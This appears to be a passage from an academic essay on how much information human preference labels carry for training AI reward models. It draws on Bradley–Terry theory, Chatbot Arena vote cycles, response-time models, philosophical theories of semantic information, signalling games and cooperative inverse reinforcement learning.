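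No set of scores could reproduce these percentages exactly. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The annotators' choices imply gaps of 0.2 for A over B and 1 for B over C, so A should beat C by 1.2, but their choices between A and C imply a gap of only 0.2. Xing proves that an exact fit exists only if the gaps cancel out around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. They do if β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, because a constant β only rescales the rewards.

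A reward model can pass this test and still be wrong. If annotators give every concise answer the same small bonus regardless of its quality, the bonuses cancel around each loop and the model fits perfectly. The fitted reward then includes a preference for conciseness that the annotators might reject on reflection.

### What labels alone cannot separate

Suppose annotators choose one program over another 73% of the time. Each row of this table would produce that result:

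| Reward gap | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | any | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 |

The chosen program could be slightly better, much better, equally good or worse. Xing proves that for any set of rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. Without defaults, the majorities show which item in each pair is better, but not by how much. A larger neural network or more labels of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity. Prior beliefs about annotators could favour one explanation, but the choice would then rest on those beliefs, not the labels.

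The result is so strong partly because the model lets every pair have its own multiplier and its own default, and two free numbers per pair can easily fit any data. A developer who knew that attention was similar across a group of pairs could rule out many explanations, but would have to learn this from something other than the labels. Randomly swapping the order of the answers would cancel a habit of choosing the first.

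### Cyclic preferences in Chatbot Arena votes

If attention varies in practice, the gaps inferred from real votes should often fail to cancel around loops. Xing tested this with 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

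The analysis split the inferred gaps into a part that a single score per model could explain and a *cyclic* part that no set of scores could. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by the squared size of the gaps. Some of this would arise by chance even if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right. Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and exceeded 3.5% in only one in twenty. A share as large as 4.2% would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

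A cyclic part can appear even when majority votes don't form a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In the three-program example, A wins every majority vote, yet the cyclic part makes up 31% of the total.

The effect in the real votes is small. The best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a perfect description of the voting rates, and perhaps 0.0013 bits after allowing for noise. The effect also depends on how ties are counted, and ties made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted them as half a win for each side, the evidence was weaker, with a 6% probability of arising by chance, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes.

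The votes also do not show that attention is the cause. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, attributes cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. One model might beat a second on accuracy, the second might beat a third on style, and the third might beat the first on brevity, even if every voter paid full attention. The Arena votes also pool many people and prompts, which Xing accepts could produce the same pattern. Xing describes the result as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it.

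### What response times reveal

Xing studied attention more directly using data from an experiment where the size of each difference was known. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) showed 25 people two tilted lines and asked which was closer to a target angle they had seen earlier. Each person made 1,344 choices over four days, taking as long as they liked, while a camera tracked their eyes. Tavares and colleagues discarded about 5% of the trials because people had spent most of the time looking at neither line. Xing analysed 31,854 choices.

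Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which line was closer to the target but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The equivalent of β, which reflects how well a person could see the differences, was six times as large for the most sensitive person as for the least.

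People also tended to choose the line they looked at longer. An extra second of looking at a line was associated with almost as large a shift towards choosing it as making it 5 degrees closer to the target. Xing cautions that people may look longer at a line because they are already leaning towards it. But in a second experiment with 20 people, Tavares and colleagues influenced where people looked by controlling when the lines appeared and disappeared. Choices shifted as their model of attention predicted, which suggests that looking affects choosing.

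These were judgements about angles, so they don't show that response times are as informative when people compare long answers from a language model. Response times would then also depend on factors such as reading speed and the length of the answers.

The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, suggests why response times help. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses once the evidence for one reaches a threshold b. The evidence builds up at an average rate v, which reflects how much better one option is. The person chooses the better option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)), so labels reveal only the product of b and v. The average response time is (b/v) tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. It also depends on the ratio of b to v, so it helps separate the two.

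Suppose a cautious annotator has b = 2 and v = 0.05, while a hasty one has b = 0.5 and v = 0.2. Both choose the better option 55% of the time, although the difference in value is four times as large for the hasty annotator. If time is in seconds, the cautious annotator takes 4 seconds on average and the hasty one takes 0.25 seconds.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this model to estimate the average preference of annotators who disagree. They prove that choices and response times together can determine this average, even if each annotator is anonymous and gives only one label. Their main proof assumes that all annotators share the same threshold, unlike the cautious and hasty annotators above, but they also discuss how to relax this assumption.

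Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. The estimate from choices alone had a similarity to the target of 0.993 to 0.994, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Adding response times raised it to 0.998. The gain was small, and the target came from fitting Bradley–Terry models to each person's choices, so the test couldn't show whether response times corrected errors in those models. They note that the standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, although recording them would be easy.

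Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger claim in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They consider a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, that sees some of a new person's choices and predicts others. They prove that for some people its predictions stay wrong even with unlimited labels, and that adding response times removes the problem. But the proof concerns a simplified transformer with one layer, which averages the labels and applies a fixed linear rule. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, unlimited labels on varied pairs determine the differences in reward, so the problem comes from how this transformer uses the labels, not from a lack of information in them.

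Response times may not solve the problem of the hidden bug either, though they can show that an annotator hurried. Xing recommends recording them to help distinguish nearly equal pairs from pairs with a large difference that annotators have missed. In the drift-diffusion model, however, an annotator who can't see the bug gathers evidence as slowly as one comparing two equally good programs, so the choices and response times would be the same. The experiment with tilted lines doesn't settle the question, because every difference was visible.

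### What a capacity bound leaves open

Anyone calculating one of these bounds first has to decide what the information is about. Cao starts the channel with what people truly want, and Xing defines the reward gap by what the annotator would conclude after full consideration. The same mathematics would apply if the channel started with what people find attractive at a glance.

Suppose annotators comparing programs pay close attention to layout but never test the code. Their votes would contain cycles only by chance. With enough varied pairs, a reward model could learn their taste in layout almost perfectly and still learn nothing about whether the code works. Annotators' capacity limits how much a learner can find out, but it doesn't determine whether that information concerns the intended goal. Annotators who have no real preference, or whom an output has deceived, can also give consistent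 labels that carry many bits.

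## Whether information has to be true

An annotator who mistakes a broken program for a working one produces a label with as many bits as a correct one. Philosophers disagree about the *veridicality thesis*, the claim that only what is true counts as information.

Four accounts of semantic information lead to different answers. None of the philosophers who developed them was writing about preference labels, so applying the accounts to feedback goes beyond what they argued.

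One label from the earlier coding example is enough to compare them. The person chose the ugly program that handles every input over the tidy one that fails on an empty file. Such labels match the person's goal 90% of the time, so this one raised from 50% to 90% the probability that the person wants code that works rather than code that only looks as if it works.

### Information as excluded possibilities

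*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) measures the information in a sentence by the possibilities it excludes. Its example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. The census has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. The sentence "the first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" excludes 60 of them and leaves 4, one for each description of the third person.

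They offered two ways to turn this into a number. If p(s) is the probability of a sentence s before any evidence, then

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

If all 64 results are equally likely, the census sentence has a cont of 60/64, or about 0.94, and an inf of 4 bits. The two measures add up differently. Suppose a person's views on speed, length and comments are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way. Learning them one at a time adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 to cont, because each fact excludes half of the remaining possibilities. Each fact adds 1 bit to inf. Inf has the same form as Shannon's measure, but its probabilities come from logic rather than from how often people send each message.

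Neither measure depends on whether a sentence is true. "This person wants working code" and "this person wants code that looks as if it works" each have an inf of 1 bit, whichever is true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel stressed that a false sentence can be highly informative in their sense. A contradiction excludes every possibility, so its cont is 1 and its inf is infinite. They accepted this and called a contradiction "too informative to be true". Critics call the result the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox.

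Feedback can produce a case like this. Suppose someone strictly prefers program A to B, B to C and C to A, while the learner assumes that everyone has a ranking. There are six possible rankings, and the learner considers them equally likely:

| Preferences reported so far | Rankings left | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| A over B, B over C | 1 | 0.83 | 2.6 bits |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 1 | infinite |

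The third preference leaves the learner with no possible ranking, yet cont and inf both reach their maximum. The person's preferences are consistent with each other but contradict the learner's assumption that everyone has a ranking. If the learner lets each preference go either way, the cycle is one of eight possible patterns, with a cont of 0.875 and an inf of 3 bits. The infinite value of inf is therefore a sign that the learner left out a possibility.

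A learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model would get no such warning. The model allows for mistakes, so it gives the cycle a probability of up to one in eight, the maximum occurring when all three programs have the same reward. However often the person repeated the cycle, the best-fitting rewards would be equal, and the learner would mistake the person's strict preferences for indifference.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel applied their measures only to sentences. For other signals, they suggested using a sentence that describes the signal, such as "this sequence of letters arrived". For a label, the sentence might be "the annotator clicked on the tidy program", which is true even when "the tidy program is better" is false. The measures can be applied to either sentence and provide no basis for choosing between them.

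### Information as certainty

Fred Dretske wanted a theory of information that could explain knowledge. *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarizes the theory from his 1981 book. In this theory, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Without the signal, the probability must be less than 1.

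On this definition, no signal can carry false information. The coding label also doesn't carry the information that the person wants working code, even if they do, because the probability is only 90%. Adding more labels doesn't change this. Five independent labels that agree raise the probability to 99.998%, which is still short of 100%. Dretske likewise held that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million tickets doesn't have the information that it will lose.

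Dretske gave three reasons for requiring certainty. First, suppose a probability of 90% were enough. One label could then inform a learner that a person wants working code, and another could inform it that the person wants short code. But the two labels together might not inform it that the person wants both, because the probability of both might be only 81%. Second, information would get lost in copying. If a label matches the person's goal 90% of the time, and a reward model independently matches the label 90% of the time, the reward model matches the goal only 82% of the time. Third, any threshold below 100% would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it is red.

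Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that the first two results are ordinary facts about evidence. People rightly become less confident in a conclusion as the number of uncertain claims it depends on grows. Information is also lost as it passes along a chain, but not all of it. In the copying example, the mutual information with the person's goal falls from 0.53 bits for the label to 0.32 bits for the reward model. Particle counters miss some particles and register others that aren't there, and Suppes thought it absurd to conclude that experiments with them convey no information. The point about thresholds is weaker against this kind of account, because information that comes in degrees doesn't need a threshold.

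Dretske's standard is easier to meet than it first appears because he excluded some possibilities from the calculation. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, or someone could tamper with the meter, but people who read a voltmeter normally assume it works. Dretske called such fixed assumptions *channel conditions* and treated the probability that they fail as zero. He admitted that choosing them is partly pragmatic.

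Scarantino and Piccinini point out that even if we assume a doorbell's wiring works, children who ring the bell and run away are too common to ignore. A developer might similarly assume that the interface records clicks correctly, but annotators' mistakes are harder to ignore when they affect one label in ten.

Some labels could still meet the standard. Suppose people who want good-looking code never choose the ugly program, while people who want working code sometimes choose the tidy one by mistake. Someone who chose the ugly program would then certainly want working code, but someone who chose the tidy one could want either.

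### Information as true content

The philosopher Luciano Floridi builds truth into the definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he defines semantic information as data that are well formed, meaningful and truthful. A contradiction therefore contains no information, which removes the paradox. He measures how informative a statement is by its distance Θ from the situation it describes:

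ι = 1 − Θ²

An exact description has a Θ of 0 and scores 1. Θ rises as a true statement becomes vaguer, reaching 1 for a statement that would be true in any situation. False statements have a negative Θ, which reaches −1 for a contradiction. Statements at either extreme score 0, while a fairly vague true statement with a Θ of 0.5 scores 0.75.

Floridi distinguishes being informative from being information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false, and "there will be between 100 and 200 people" is true. Only the true statement is information in Floridi's sense, but the false one is more informative, and a caterer who relied on it would prepare almost the right amount of food.

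If we treat a label as a report that the chosen program better serves the person's goal, nine out of ten labels are true and so count as information. This standard is looser than Dretske's, because a true label counts even if the annotator could easily have been wrong. However, the learner can't tell which labels are true, and it can't calculate Θ without already knowing the person's goal.

A learned description of someone's goals can be useful without being wholly true. Cevolani (2011), in *Verisimilitude and strongly semantic information*, discusses theories that treat truth and content as separate ingredients of *verisimilitude*, or closeness to the whole truth. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe what a person wants from code. One description covers all ten and gets nine right, so it matches 90% of the truth. Another gets one fact right and leaves the rest open, so depending on how the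 rest are filled in, it could match anywhere from 10% to 100%. One measure Cevolani describes combines the best and worst cases. With equal weights, it gives the detailed but partly false description 0.9 and the cautious true one 0.55. But the measure counts every fact equally, so the detailed description would score 0.9 even if its one mistake were about whether the code should work.

### Information as a change in probability

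Scarantino and Piccinini reject the veridicality thesis. In their view, a signal carries natural information about something if it makes that thing more likely than it would be without the signal. A ringing doorbell carries information about a visitor even when children rang it and ran away, because a visitor is usually there when the bell rings. It carries the information that a visitor is *probably* at the door, not that one is there, and this can be true even when nobody is.

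The coding label easily meets this condition. The probability that the person wants working code is 90% if they choose the ugly program and 10% if they choose the tidy one. The label would carry this information even if the person wanted good-looking code and had clicked on the ugly program by mistake.

Scarantino's *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* measures a signal's effect on each possibility by the base-2 logarithm of its probability after the signal divided by its probability before. The label gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, for working code and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, for good-looking code. The average of these, weighted by 90% and 10%, is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information calculated earlier.

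Scarantino argues that a full account of a signal should report both how much each probability changed and where it ended up. Suppose 1% of users want code without comments, and a label that is right 90% of the time, both for these users and for everyone else, identifies a user as one of them. The probability that the user is one of them rises from 1% to 8%, a gain of about 3 bits. But the user is still 92% likely to want comments, so a learner that removed comments because of this label would usually be wrong.

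### Arguments for and against the veridicality thesis

Dretske argued that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that a false proposition is still a proposition, and false testimony is still testimony, so the word "false" alone doesn't show that false information isn't information.

Floridi offers a test to show that false information is more like the decoy. A male policeman is both male and a policeman, and a false proposition is both false and a proposition. But Floridi says "the earth has two moons" is not both false and information about the earth's moons. Scarantino and Piccinini object that the test assumes what it is supposed to prove, because anyone who thinks information can be false will say that the sentence is both.

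Floridi also imagines someone replacing every true sentence in a chemistry manuscript with its negation. The manuscript seems to have lost its information, but if falsehoods count as information, it contains as much as before. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that people who worry about losing information rarely care about the total amount. They say the manuscript has lost its original information, and the information that replaced it is less valuable.

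The link between information and knowledge is a better argument that information must be true. People seek information because they want to know things, and nobody can know something false. Scarantino and Piccinini accept that a theory of knowledge may need a notion of information that requires truth, but they argue that cognitive science, which also has to explain mistakes, needs a broader one. For example, an animal that runs from a harmless noise may be responding to a real correlation between such noises and predators.

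They also point out that some information is neither true nor false. A passenger who hears "Buckle up" learns what to do, but the phrase doesn't describe anything, and Floridi's theory is not meant to cover such cases. Some feedback may be like this. If someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, the push may be closer to an instruction than a report. It would then make little sense to ask whether the push is true, though a learner could still infer that the person wants to keep the vase.

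### Doubts about probability-raising

Stegmann's *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* separates the question of what animals can do with signals that raise probabilities from the question of whether raising probabilities is what scientists mean by "information".

He thinks the probabilistic theories do well on the first. In experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla, rats learned to associate a tone with an electric shock as strongly as possible when shocks came with 40% of tones and never without one. When the probability of a shock was 20% with or without the tone, they hardly learned the association. An animal can therefore learn a lot from an unreliable signal if the signal changes the probability of the outcome.

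Stegmann is more doubtful about the second question. Researchers may say that a food carries information about illness when a rat avoids it after getting sick once, although one coincidence doesn't establish a correlation. Treating information as probability-raising also gives signals too much content. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm makes it more likely that an eagle is coming, but also that something with feathers or two eyes is coming, and that other monkeys are running into the bushes. Researchers say only that the call carries information about the eagle.

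Labels have the same problem. A person's choice of the ugly program may raise the probability that they want working code, but also that they dislike comments, have years of experience or tested both programs. Raising the probability of each isn't enough to determine which one the label is about. Dretske's account doesn't determine this either, since he accepts that one signal can carry many pieces of information.

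### How far to trust a label

The accounts classify labels from the annotator in the coding example differently. A correct label here is one that matches the person's goal:

| What information requires | Is a correct label information about the goal? | Is a mistaken one? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding possibilities | Yes | Yes |
| Making something certain | No | No |
| Being true | Yes | No |
| Raising a probability | Yes | Yes |

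Most real labels inform a learner about what a person wants if information only has to make a conclusion more probable, but almost none do if it has to make the conclusion certain.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Scarantino and Piccinini note that Dretske let information *about* something come in degrees and required certainty only for the information *that* something is so. They agree that a signal can carry the natural information that something is so only if it is so. Both sides can therefore say that the label makes one goal 90% likely without proving it. Stegmann calls the choice of word a "terminological question" for anyone studying what organisms do with such signals. A learner that updates its probabilities would do the same calculation whatever we called the result.

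Suppose a learner treats 90% reliable labels as certain and permanently rejects a goal whenever a label counts against it. After ten labels on pairs that separate the two goals, there is a 65% chance that at least one label was wrong and the learner has rejected the person's actual goal. The correct labels will usually have ruled out the other goal too, leaving none. A learner that treats the labels as evidence can still use them when they conflict. If eight labels favour working code and two favour good-looking code, the odds are about 530,000 to one for working code.

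These odds depend on the annotator being right 90% of the time, independently on each pair. A single label can't show whether this is true, and taking it for granted amounts to treating it as one of Dretske's channel conditions. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the annotator never tests the programs and always picks the tidy one, whichever goal they have. If the annotator picks the tidy program ten times in a row, a learner that ignores this possibility will put the odds that they want good-looking code at 3.5 billion to one. A learner that allows for it will put the probability at only 71%. After fifty tidy choices in a row, the second learner will assign a 99% probability to the annotator never testing the programs, and nearly even odds to the two goals.

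## The view that a signal's content comes from how sender and receiver use it

A click on the left-hand answer has no built-in meaning. If every annotator clicked on the worse answer and the learner knew this, the labels would work just as well. Some philosophers hold that a signal's meaning depends on how its sender and receiver use it. They study this with a simple model called a *signalling game*, which David Lewis described in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later recast in terms of evolution and learning.

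Most of this work is about animals and the origins of language. Treating an annotator as the sender and a learner as the receiver extends it to a case these philosophers did not discuss.

### Signalling games

In a signalling game, the sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal to the receiver, who sees only that signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine each player's payoff.

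Suppose the state is what a person wants from a coding assistant, which is equally likely to be code that works or code that looks as if it works. The person shows a red or a blue card, and the assistant writes one kind of code or the other. Both get a payoff of 1 if the person receives the kind they want and 0 if not. If the person uses red for working code and blue for the other kind, and the assistant responds accordingly, both always get 1. Swapping the colours would work equally well, so which colour means what is a convention. Both arrangements are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own habits.

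David Lewis assumed that the players choose their habits rationally. Skyrms showed that natural selection or trial and error can produce the same habits. *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Peter Lewis, describes the process with urns. Each state has an urn of coloured balls, and the sender draws a ball to decide which signal to send. If the payoff is good, the sender adds more balls of that colour to the urn. If the receiver learns in a similar way, a chance bias towards red in one state tends to grow into a convention, and neither player has to understand it.

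Players don't always reach a perfect convention. Martínez cites three-state simulations in *Deception as Cooperation* in which just under 5% of runs never did. Players can also settle into *pooling*, where the sender sends the same signal in every state and the receiver ignores it. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) explain in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that pooling is common when one state is much more likely than the others.

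Feedback could break down in the same way. Suppose 95% of people want working code, the rest want good-looking code, and people's labels match what they want 90% of the time. After a label that favours good-looking code, the chance that the person wants working code is still 68%, so an assistant that goes by the more likely preference will write working code whatever the label. People who notice that their labels make no difference have little reason to choose carefully.

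### Skyrms's measure of content

Skyrms defines the content of a signal as a list with one entry for each state:

log₂(P(state | signal) / P(state))

These are the same log ratios that Scarantino uses. In the coding example, where labels are right 90% of the time, choosing the ugly but working program gives the list (+0.85, −2.32), where the first number is for working code. The weighted average is again 0.53 bits. Choosing the tidy program gives (−2.32, +0.85), which has the same average but the opposite content, so the list also shows which goal the label favours.

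A signal that reduces a state's probability to zero has an entry of −∞ for that state. Skyrms says such a signal has *propositional content*, the kind a sentence has. Its content is that one of the remaining states is the case. The coding label rules out no state, so it has no propositional content.

Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* shows that no signal can be false on this account. A false signal would have to occur in a state it rules out, but a signal rules out only states in which it never occurs. Vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give their leopard alarm when they see a cheetah. On Skyrms's account, the call can mean at most "leopard or cheetah", which is true, so it isn't a false alarm, though we might want to call it one. The account therefore implies something like the veridicality thesis, though for different reasons, and it cannot describe a mistaken label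 as a false report of what someone wants.

### How a signal can have false content

Birch proposes that a signal's content is what it would indicate if the players used it perfectly, that is, in the *separating equilibrium* nearest to their actual situation. In a separating equilibrium, each state has its own signal.

Birch illustrates this with a game in which an animal can call to a relative for water. Suppose water is worth 1 to a needy animal and 0.6 to a healthy one, the relative loses 0.4 by giving it, and each animal values the other's welfare half as much as its own. A healthy animal that gets water then gains 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so calling is worthwhile if the animal loses less than that by calling. If it loses 0.3, there can be an equilibrium where needy animals always call, healthy ones sometimes do, and the relative sometimes gives water. If it lost slightly more than 0.4, only needy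 animals would call, so the call means "I am needy" and is false when a healthy animal makes it.

For labels, the nearest separating equilibrium is presumably one where annotators make no mistakes. Choosing the ugly program would then mean "this person wants working code", and one in ten of those labels would be false.

This works because the example has two goals and two possible labels. Birch admits that the account has difficulty when there are more states than signals, because they can't be matched one to one. This is normal for preference labels, since a label has two values and people may have thousands of goals. We could sort the goals into two groups, such as "wants working code" and "wants something else", but the content would then depend on how we sorted them. Birch calls this the *partition problem* and has no solution to it. It also affects other accounts based on information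 theory, because they all need someone to specify the possible states.

Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content. *Informational content* is the probability of each state given the signal, which for the label is (0.9, 0.1). *Functional content* depends on which states make the signal worth using. To find it, they first calculate a baseline, the payoff each player would get if the receiver ignored all signals and chose the best single act. They then look for states in which the signal leads to an act that gives both players more than their baseline. If there are several, each counts in proportion to its probability and to how far the payoff exceeds the baseline.

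In the coding example the baseline is 0.5, because an assistant that ignored the labels would be right half the time. When someone chooses the ugly program, the assistant writes working code. Both players get 1 if the person wants working code and 0 if not. Only the first state makes the practice worth continuing, so the functional content is (1, 0), or "this person wants working code". A mistaken label is false, although it has the same informational content as a correct one.

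A signal can keep its meaning even if it is false half the time. Shea and colleagues describe a species in which high-quality males always give a costly display and low-quality males sometimes do. At one equilibrium, half of the displaying males are low-quality. The display still means "high quality" because responding to it benefits a female only if the male is high-quality.

Functional content also depends on what the annotator gains from labelling. Suppose a company pays annotators a fixed sum per label and they never use the assistant. Nothing the assistant does can raise their payoff above the baseline, so by this definition their labels have no functional content, even if each one carries 0.53 bits about the goal. That seems too strict, since the labels could still train a good assistant. But it points to a weakness in the arrangement, since nothing corrects these annotators if their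 habits drift. Shea and colleagues acknowledge that their definition needs more work when the players' interests differ. If the sender benefits in one state and the receiver in another, the definition can only give the signal a separate content for each player.

### When a signal misleads

Skyrms calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls it deceptive if senders also send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense.

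Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's definition of misleading is too broad. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you turn over the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under each of the other cups rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is empty, so a false possibility has become more likely. By Skyrms's definition you have been misled, even though you have only ruled out a wrong answer. A learner considering three goals would be in the same position if it found out that the person didn't want one of them.

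The definition also allows two misleading signals to add up to an improvement. Suppose the first of three goals is the true one:

| Change in the learner's probabilities | Misleading by Skyrms's definition? |
|---|---|
| From 33%, 33%, 33% to 40%, 40%, 20% | Yes, because the second goal rises |
| From 40%, 40%, 20% to 50%, 25%, 25% | Yes, because the third goal rises |
| From 33%, 33%, 33% to 50%, 25%, 25% | No |

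Fallis and Lewis say instead that a signal misleads if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. By this standard, none of the changes in the table is misleading. They leave open how to measure accuracy, and the choice occasionally matters. The logarithmic rule depends only on the probability of the true state, while the Brier rule adds up the squared errors for every state. Suppose a label changes a learner's probabilities for three goals from 40%, 30% and 30% to 42%, 58% and 0%, and the first goal is again the true one. Accuracy improves slightly by the logarithmic rule. By the Brier rule, the error rises from 0.54 to 0.67, because the learner now gives a probability of 58% to one wrong goal.

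With only two goals, all these definitions agree. A mistaken label in the coding example lowers the probability of the person's actual goal from 50% to 10%, so it misleads the learner.

Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Once this mimicry is established, the signal raises the probabilities of a mate and a predator in the same proportion and rules out only that nobody is there. Because the signal makes the probabilities more accurate, Fallis and Lewis's view implies that it neither misleads nor deceives the male, an odd consequence that they accept. Functional content seems to handle this case better. Responding benefits a male only when a mate is there, so the signal means "mate" and the predator's version is false.

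Martínez objects to judging signals one at a time. The sender and receiver together create a communication channel between states and acts, and their payoffs determine how bad each kind of error is. A code can serve both players well even if some of its signals count as deceptive by Skyrms's definition. For example, if one label in ten is wrong, the wrong labels mislead the learner, but following every label makes it right 90% of the time instead of 50%.

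It can still matter who sends the misleading signals. A reader replying to Davis's *Comment on 'Deception as Cooperation'* argued that deceivers depend on the many honest senders who use the same code, because receivers can't easily tell the two groups apart. For example, one annotator in ten might deliberately aim for the wrong answer but slip as often as everyone else. If the learner can't identify these annotators, it has to treat every label as 82% reliable, and the information in each label falls from 0.53 to 0.32 bits.

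### Scrambling the signals

Another way to test whether information is useful is to destroy it and see what happens. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. For example, some birds hide food around a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random part of the forest, its memories would no longer match its surroundings, and it would be more likely to starve. Swapping rocks between fields would make almost no difference to how long the rocks last.

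They define the *value of information* as

value = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

where V measures how well the system has maintained itself after a chosen period. The value is negative if the information does harm. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better if it sensed nothing.

Often only part of the information matters. In one of their simulations, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which. The agent therefore has log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information about the food. But it can reach the three central places without moving, so it would do just as well knowing only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. That takes 1.37 bits, which is the semantic information. The *semantic efficiency* is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

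Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose survival because they wanted a measure that does not depend on a goal assigned from outside. They argue that information serving an assigned goal has meaning for whoever assigned it, not for the system. This objection matters less for training feedback, because we want to know whether the feedback serves the goal of the person who gave it. We can therefore adapt their theory, in a way they do not propose, by replacing survival with success at that person's goal.

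In the coding example, an assistant that follows one label gives the person what they want 90% of the time. If we randomly swapped labels between people with different goals, it would succeed 50% of the time, so the label's value is 40 percentage points. If the annotator is wrong 90% of the time and the learner doesn't account for this, the value is −40 points. Helpful and harmful feedback therefore have different values, even though both carry the same number of bits.

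To apply the same test to a whole data set, developers could train one assistant on the real labels and another on the same labels shuffled among the pairs, then compare how often each writes working code. They could also shuffle only some of the labels. Suppose the real labels convey four independent bits, about empty files, comments, variable names and indentation. If scrambling the last three has no effect on whether the code works, the semantic efficiency for that goal is 25%.

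The test needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the labels. For code, developers could run the programs, but for advice about a difficult decision they might have nothing better than more human judgements. The result also depends on what the learner already knows. Some language models improve even when trained on random rewards, so a small difference between the two assistants might be due more to the model than to the labels. The test can also miss information that appears in more than one place. If annotators' written comments repeat what their labels convey, scrambling either one alone may not make the assistant worse, even though scrambling both would.

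### Acting and teaching

The meaning of a demonstration depends on whether the person is trying to teach. A robot watching someone make coffee as quickly as possible won't learn where the spare beans are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

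Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour and assumes that the person is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show with a small example that this isn't always the best way to teach. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and to begin with the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples:

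| The person makes | Value of the person's items | The robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, while a person who wants to teach it makes one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. The person who ignores the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5, but the teacher does so whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The teacher's choice therefore conveys 1.39 bits about θ, compared with 1 bit for the other person's. Teaching helps little in this example because most people have a clear preference and would make the same choice either way. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3.

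The robot has to know whether the person it is watching is teaching or merely acting on their own preferences. If it expects a teacher, it will take two staples to mean that θ is below 0.45. If the person was merely acting and θ is 0.49, the robot has ruled out the true value. As in a signalling game, the content of the demonstration depends on how the person and the robot use it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid with several areas of reward. A demonstrator who only collected reward went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest, while one who was teaching visited other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher inferred the reward more accurately and later collected more of it.

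The teacher did best when the robot expected a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration. One that expected perfection couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best route.

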